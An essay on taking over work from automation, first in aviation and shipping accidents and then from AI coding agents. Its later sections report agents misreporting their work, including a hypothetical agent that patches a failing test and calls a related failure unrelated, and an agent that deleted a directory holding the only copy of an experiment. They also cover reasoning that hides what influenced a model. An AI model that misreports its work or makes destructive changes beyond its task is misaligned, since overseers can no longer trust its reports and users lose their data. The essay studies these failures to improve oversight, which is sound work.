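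Even without such a message, the crew could have found the error by regularly comparing the two navigation systems. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on the automation, and also their training, the company's procedures and the design of the bridge. Lee and Seppelt note that officers who plot positions on a paper chart also check each other's work, share their doubts and teach each other. The electronic chart removed the plotting and, less visibly, this informal safeguard, which nobody had designed.

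### More messages than a crew can use

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The fault display showed dozens of messages, many with a procedure to follow, and the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through them. They landed safely in Singapore nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

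The crew of Qantas 32 had several advantages over the copilots of Air France 447. Five pilots were in the cockpit, the aircraft remained controllable, and a long runway was close by. They could hold the aircraft in a steady pattern while they read the display. They also did not follow every instruction on it. They decided against the fuel transfers it listed because they did not know which parts of the fuel system were still intact. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he gave up tracking everything that had failed and asked what still worked instead.

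The safe landing suggests that a crew can survive a flood of messages if it can fly the aircraft without reading them, but it does not show that the messages were well designed. With two pilots and four minutes, the same list could have been useless or harmful. De Crespigny's question also points to what a fault list leaves out. A pilot planning a landing has to know which brakes, flaps and controls still work.

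### The same fault with different crews

One crew's success may come down to luck or an unusual captain. In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014) gave ten crews the same problem in a simulator at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. All twenty pilots flew the A330 professionally. In the scenario, the automatic fuel management failed in mid-Atlantic, and this failure hid a leak of 1.5 kilograms per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour. The crews had to discover that they were losing fuel as well as information about it.

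The simulation ended when a crew had chosen where to divert, and the researchers calculated how much fuel would be left on landing. The best crew would have had about 4,470 kilograms, while the worst would have run out before reaching the airport, 500 kilograms short. Crews lost between 41% and 94% of the fuel that could leak, and flew between 6% and 49% further than they needed to reach the nearest suitable airport.

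The weaker crews waited for further warnings, reset the computers repeatedly or assumed the computer was the problem. Some followed one checklist after another, expecting the procedures to make things clear, but each step changed the aircraft's state and made the fault harder to understand. The better crews knew how a fuel system works, assumed the worst and checked their expectations against other readings. Pilots who understood the system evidently learned more from the same display.

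Mohrmann and colleagues found a wide range of outcomes, but their explanation for it is less convincing. They say that poor awareness of the automation directly reduced safety margins, which goes further than their data. They ranked the ten crews and then looked for differences in behaviour that could explain each step in the ranking. With so few crews, many differences coincide, and the researchers chose which ones to call causes.

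That range matters for judging the real accidents, because poor information did not make them inevitable, even if it seems that way in hindsight. Better information might still have prevented them, but other crews, including the previous Lion Air crew, had handled similar problems safely. The same engine on the China Airlines aircraft had lost thrust on two flights in the four days before the accident, at 41,000 and 43,000 feet, and both times the crew restarted it at 30,000 feet or below. Other A330 crews had lost their airspeed indications in cruise and flown on safely.

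The right message is also easier to write in hindsight. Anyone who knows how Flight 006 ended can pick out the control wheel's position from dozens of readings, but a designer has to choose what to report before the flight, and every extra alert gives crews more to deal with on other flights. A fair test is whether the automation already had the missing information. The autopilot's limit was fixed and known, the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver had detected the loss of its signal, and the Airbus computers had rejected the airspeeds before they disconnected the autopilot. In these cases, the designers could have made the automation report that information. MCAS used only one sensor, so it would have had to compare two before it could report a disagreement.

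### What counts as an automation failure

The automation in several of these accidents did not fail in the strict sense. The China Airlines autopilot worked to its limit, and MCAS did what its designers had specified. Shorrock and Straeter (2004) point out in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, a report on air traffic management, that engineers call software reliable if it meets its specification. Reliable software can therefore cause an accident, and components that each work as intended can together endanger a system.

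Skraaning and Jamieson (2023), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, used three aviation events to argue against so narrow a definition. They also reject the broadest one, which counts any misunderstanding by the operator as a failure of the automation. Their classification has three main groups:

- *Elementary failures*, in which the automation's own hardware or logic breaks down.
- *Systemic failures*, in which it works as designed but receives bad data, operates outside the conditions it was built for or hides a fault elsewhere.
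- *Interaction breakdowns*, in which the operator cannot see or understand what it is doing, for instance because it has a hidden mode.

The scheme lists slips and misconceptions by people and organisations separately. It classes both MCAS acting on a bad sensor and an autopilot masking uneven thrust as systemic failures. The *Royal Majesty* accident fits more than one group, because the ship's GPS receiver lost its signal and then continued in a mode the crew had not noticed.

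Endsley objected that the scheme mixes causes with effects. An operator may misunderstand the automation because of poor training or because the automation is needlessly complicated, and she thought that listing this misunderstanding as a human slip blamed the operator. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. She preferred to map the barriers between a fault and an accident, such as design, training and company policy. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had attributed most of the slips to causes such as inadequate training and excessive workload, and that they meant the list to help researchers design realistic experiments, not to model how accidents happen.

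Endsley's criticism is right for anyone trying to prevent accidents, because a designer who knows only that MCAS was a systemic failure still does not know which barrier to add. But the classification shows how little the experiments resemble the accidents. Kanaan and Donmez used it to sort experiments on driving automation and found only two with a systemic failure, so whether people respond differently to such failures is largely untested. The dispute is also relevant to the nuclear simulator experiment in which a valve stuck while the computerised procedures kept working. Endsley accepted most of the criticisms of that experiment, but she agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that such a fault was a relevant test.

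*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) proposes four classes of failure based on how people and automation interact, as a complement to the original scheme. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, focuses on what the crew should be able to see, including the automation's current targets, whether it is approaching a limit, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. This list matches the accidents well. The crew of Flight 006 needed to know that the automation was approaching its limit, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed to know whether its data were valid, and the Lion Air crew needed to know how to intervene.

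### Safeguards against each pattern

Automation can hide a problem by compensating for it, so crews need early warning that it is nearing its limit. A display can show how much of its available control the automation is using, and an alert can sound well before none is left. On Flight 006, an alert when the control wheel reached 20 degrees would have left the autopilot with about an eighth of its range. A lower threshold gives more time, but turbulence can briefly demand a large correction, and crews learn to ignore an alert that sounds in every patch of rough air. The alert should therefore sound when a correction lasts or keeps growing.

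A staged transfer would have removed the second danger on that flight, the sudden loss of the correction. Boeing's training manual already described one. After an engine failure, the pilot was to add thrust and trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, so that the autopilot had little left to hand over, and only then disconnect it, with a firm hold on the controls. Software could support this by warning a pilot who tries to disconnect while the wheel is far off centre, or by removing the correction gradually. But a staged transfer risks confusion about who controls what. On Air France 447, the two copilots took control from each other without saying so, and at one point both moved their sticks at once. A system that hands over one function at a time has to show which ones the pilot now has.

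Automation should also keep helping after it hands back control, which is difficult when its sensors have failed. On Air France 447, the flight director gave commands when it should have stayed off, and the stall warning stopped too soon. The BEA recommended that the authorities review the logic of both. A general rule would be to remove guidance that depends on doubtful data until the crew deliberately restores it, but to keep a warning on until there is good evidence that the danger has passed. This would cause some false warnings but make it less likely that a warning stops while the danger remains.

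Airbus fault displays already put urgent messages first, which helps when many arrive at once. They could also group messages by cause, listing the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law under "airspeed data disagree". This grouping would be an automated diagnosis, and a wrong one would mislead the crew, as wrong advice has misled participants in experiments. The burst engine on Qantas 32 caused a combination of faults that no designer had foreseen, so the full list has to remain available, ideally beside a summary of what still works.

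Some handovers should not depend on a person. If the driver ignores a takeover request, an approved automated lane-keeping system must slow the car to a stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can often hold its pitch and thrust for a while. Before its Pitot probes iced over, Air France 447 was flying steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. The airspeed on the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. If the computers had held the existing pitch and thrust for that minute, using attitude sensors that do not depend on the probes, the crew might have taken over with the airspeed displays working again. This is a judgment made in hindsight, and holding the last settings would be dangerous if the attitude data were wrong or the aircraft were already close to a stall.

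The safe fallback for MCAS was to do nothing. Boeing's revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. When it acts, it pushes the nose down only once per event, and only so far that the pilots can still overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

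## Taking back work from AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by using tools, for instance to run commands, edit files or browse the web. A person who takes over from one usually has more time than a pilot, who has to keep the aircraft flying while working out what went wrong. But the agent may have taken hundreds of steps, and its changes may be spread across many files and databases. An agent also usually reports a lot about its work, unlike the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver, which reported too little about its own fault, so the person has to work out which parts of the report are true.

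### What comes back with the work

An agent may hand back its work because it has reached a limit on steps or cost, has hit an error it cannot get past, or needs an answer. It may also say that it has finished when it hasn't, which is a silent failure.

When an AI agent fails, the visible problem may appear long after its cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traces 1,184 failed runs of command-line coding agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps.

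Agents often don't notice that anything is wrong. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs on software, computer-use and science tasks. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Agents on software tasks often missed their errors when reasoning but recovered anyway because of feedback from the environment. Agents on computer-use tasks more often noticed an error but did not recover.

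A passing result doesn't guarantee that an agent did no damage along the way. One agent, whose project passed its final check, had run out of disk space during the build and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

### A half-finished change

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make an online shop's discount codes expire at midnight, then goes to a meeting. At step 7, the agent wrongly assumes the expiry dates in the database are in local time and converts them to universal time. They were already in universal time, which is an hour behind the shop's clocks in summer, so the conversion moves every date an hour too early. The agent then edits four files to add the expiry check.

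At step 16, a test fails because a code expired at eleven o'clock. The agent adds an hour inside the expiry check, and the test passes. At step 27 the agent reaches its limit, and a test of the sales report is now failing. Its closing note reads: "Expiry dates work. One unrelated test still fails."

The test is related, because the sales report reads the same dates. If the programmer believes the note, she will probably open the report and add an hour there too. All the tests will then pass, but the code will correct one mistake in two places, and anything else that reads the dates will still be wrong. To fix this properly, she has to undo the conversion and remove the extra hour. Version control, the software that stores earlier versions of code, can restore the four files in seconds, but not the database.

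A better note would have sent her to the database first:

| What the note should contain | In this example |
|---|---|
| The task as the agent interpreted it, and whether each requirement is met, unmet or unknown | Codes expire at midnight, shop time: unknown |
| Every change, including changes outside the code, and how to reverse it | Four files edited; all expiry dates moved back an hour; to reverse, add an hour |
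| Assumptions the agent did not check | The stored dates were in local time |
| Tests run, their results, and anything altered to make them pass | Expiry test failed at step 16 and passed after the agent added an hour |
| Unfinished work and unexplained failures | Sales report test fails, cause unknown |
| The last point at which everything worked | Step 6 |
| What the person has to decide or do next | Confirm which time zone the database uses |

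Ordinary software can fill in much of this table from its records, including the edited files, the commands and the test results. Only the model can supply the interpretation and the assumptions, and it may leave out the assumption that matters because nothing in the run marked it as doubtful. The note should therefore separate the two kinds of entry so the programmer knows which to check. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a note helps people take over.

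### Reading and rewinding a run

Researchers have tested tools for inspecting what an agent did. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) began with interviews of five developers who built teams of agents. The developers read the agents' messages in one long text file, often 50 to 100 messages or more for a single task. To test a fix, they had to restart the whole run and wait for it to reach the faulty step again.

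The tool that followed, AGDebugger, saves the state of every agent before each message. The user can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. A diagram shows each new attempt as a branch. In the discount example, this would let the programmer test an idea about the cause, which a replay can't do. She could return to step 7, write that the dates are in universal time and see whether the rest of the run then succeeds.

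When a user rewinds an agent, AGDebugger can return the agent's browser to the right page and scroll position, but it can't restore the state of the website's server, so any order the agent has placed still stands. An agent can also take a different course each time it runs, so a success after an edit may be luck. To be confident in a fix, the user has to run the agent with the edit more than once.

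Fourteen people with experience of language models tried AGDebugger. In the first part of the study, six of them looked for errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. They had 15 minutes for each run and spent about ten minutes reading before editing anything. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a reduced version that had no rewinding, though five of the six preferred the full version.

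In the second part, eight other people got a list of the known errors and half an hour to steer one run to the right answer. They rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5, but only two succeeded. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the tool. In some cases, it may be quicker to take the work back from the agents completely.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that shows its plan before it starts and lets the user edit it. During the run, the user can also take over the browser and must approve actions that are hard to undo. She can later compare the work with the edited plan, but the plan can't cover choices that arise only during the run.

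Those choices caused problems in later studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company ran three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find one, and only three participants noticed.

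Participants found the log wordy and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point. The log could also be wrong. After a pizza order, it listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

In the second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when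 the outline of its process is sensible.

The third study added the checklist to the full log and compared this version with the ordinary log. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful improvement. When they spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 without it. But when they missed one, they were more confident in their mistake with the checklist, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 without it.

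The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A real checklist filled in by the same model would probably have the same flaw. The ticks may explain the extra confidence, much as detailed displays made drivers feel better informed than they were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that many participants did the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out the results. A programmer checking two days of an agent's work can't redo it all that way.

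### How often software finds the step that went wrong

Software might point to the faulty step, so that people don't have to spend so long reading the log. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, they count the earliest, which is step 7 in the discount example.

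Three experts labelled 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, identifying which agent caused each failure and at which step. The work took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but no method identified the exact step in more than 14.2%.

Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked several of them to find the step in runs from the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the shorter runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the longer ones, at 39.3%. The second figure matches 11 correct answers out of 28, so a single run could change the models' ranking.

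Adding structure to the search also helps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to map which steps relied on the results of earlier ones, then to trace the failure back along those links. It found the exact step at fault in 52.7% of all Who&When runs.

Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a collection of short runs in which researchers planted the errors. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank steps by their wording. The method found 90.9% of these planted errors, but 27.1% of the errors in TraceElephant, a set of failures that arose naturally. Planted errors may have recognisable wording that such a program would pick up.

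Long natural runs most closely resemble what a person faces when she takes over from an agent. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 of them in *LongRCA Bench*. Rahman and colleagues also tested six large models on their software and computer-use runs.

| Runs | Average length in steps | Exact step found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | 22 | 14.2% | Zhang, Yin and colleagues |
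| Who&When, DeFA in 2026 | 22 | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, planted errors | 7.5 | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | 27 | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| Software tasks, best of six large models | 28 | 26.8% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Computer-use tasks, best of six large models | 33 | 32.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
| LongRCA Bench, best method | 156 | 24.1% | Zhang, Feng and colleagues |

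The rows differ in models, tasks and what counts as a step, so length alone does not explain the differences. Some of the errors may also be in the labels. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a long failed run may not always have one obvious step where the failure began.

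A method that names a step close to the error could still save the programmer a lot of reading. On Who&When, a model that read the whole log found the exact step in 17.9% of runs, far fewer than DeFA, but the two methods came within three steps about equally often (68.5% and 71.7%). Many of these runs have only about nine steps, so coming within three doesn't narrow the search much. In LongRCA Bench, where five steps either way is a small part of the log, the best method came that close in 37.4% of runs.

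On a long run, then, a programmer who trusts the diagnosis will start at the wrong step about three times in four. If she edits the code there, she makes a commission error, as many of the students with AFIRA did. Programmers may learn to trust the tool on short, easy runs and then rely on it for a long one, although errors this frequent should make them wary. No experiment seems to have measured how often programmers follow a wrong diagnosis of an agent's run.

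Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labelled runs, and it found the first mistake in a run more accurately than the large models did. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at the same task, agents' success on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This suggests such a model could help more by choosing among attempts before anyone has to take over than by explaining a failure afterwards.

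The programmer can also check a diagnosis by rewinding to the suspected step, correcting it and running the agent again. Before that, she should make sure that the agent is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out causes such as a broken dependency or an unreliable test, for instance by running the same code in a different environment. It also recommends recording the cause as unresolved when the evidence fits more than one explanation. This is more useful than a guess to someone taking over, because she then knows to keep looking.

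### Why the model's reasons may not be the real ones

The programmer may look for the cause of an action in the reasoning that many agents write out before they act. That reasoning doesn't necessarily describe the computation behind the action, because the model produces it like any other text, by predicting what comes next. A summary at the end of the run is even less direct evidence of the cause, since the model composes it from whatever the log contains.

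*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) calls generated explanations an unreliable way to tell whether a model read the evidence correctly. In one of the 2023 experiments it cites, Turpin and others gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions and justified the choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern.

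Models that reason at length before they answer can also fail to mention what influenced their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

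There is little sign that the problem has gone away. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that its written reasoning is less useful to outside readers for judging what the model is doing. Many companies also hide their models' full reasoning. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that the cause of a failure may lie in this hidden reasoning and become visible only later in the run.

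A model can also give a wrong answer about a failure even when it has the relevant information. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they processed failed runs. For one model, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial agents.

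Stated reasons are still useful as a list of things to check. If the agent wrote at step 7 that the dates were in local time, the programmer can look in the database and see that they aren't, without knowing whether that statement caused the conversion. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) similarly tests whether individual claims in coding agents' reasoning are true and how they affect the code. It also cites research that traced most failures of command-line coding agents to errors such as acting on false premises. Such premises are often easy to check once somebody has found them, but the most dangerous are those the agent never wrote down.

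### Whether people can still do the work

A programmer has to understand the code to check a premise, and working with AI may leave her understanding it less well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library. A random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers most need when they take over from an agent. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

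Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more. Explanations may have helped, but each group had only two to seven members, who chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations may be keener to learn. The assistant also only answered requests in a side panel, so these programmers probably saw more of the work than someone who leaves an agent alone for an hour.

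Two other studies also link AI use to poorer skill development, but neither establishes the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the final round, though people who struggle may be more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower growth in skill, except among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The paper suggests that strong programmers may use AI to add to their practice, while others use it as a replacement.

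These experiments studied learning, so they apply more to Bainbridge's second generation of operators than to the first. An experienced programmer will not lose her debugging skills in an afternoon, but she can quickly lose familiarity with her own project because she no longer writes the code and may not read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that had told its programmers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold over early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

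When people reviewed the AI's changes, they were thorough. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. But almost a third of the AI's changes reached the end of the process without any human review, so whoever takes over that code later may be the first person to study it. These figures come from one company and do not show whether its software got worse.

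Reviewers with too much to read may rely on the agent's description of its change. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking these descriptions to how much reviewers engage with a change and whether they accept it. An inaccurate description can mislead people when they approve the code and again when someone uses the description to understand a failure.

### How far the older findings apply

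Some findings from cockpits and control rooms probably apply directly to AI agents, because they are more about people than machines. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants lost track of the agents while doing other things, and many accepted a wrong answer even though the evidence against it was on the screen, as the Berlin students did. Operators who had other work to do got little help from a table of changes, and the same may be true of a programmer who supervises five agents by reading their logs.

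Other findings may not carry over to AI agents. Seeing AFIRA fail once made students check more carefully, but AFIRA could fail in only a few ways. Rahman and colleagues sorted agents' mistakes into 78 types, and a programmer who has learned to look for invented test results may still overlook a deleted directory. Research on takeover requests assumes that the machine has to hand back control at a bad moment. An agent could often stop at a good moment, such as just after all the tests have passed and before it changes a database.

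Hardly anyone has studied the takeover itself, which is the biggest gap in the research. People in these studies judged finished answers or steered agents towards an answer the researchers already knew, but they did not take over unfinished work and complete it. An experiment could stop coding agents partway through real tasks and give each programmer the model's own summary, a record made by ordinary software, or both. It would have to measure how long the programmers took to finish, which faults remained in the code, and whether they found changes outside it, such as the shifted dates in the database.
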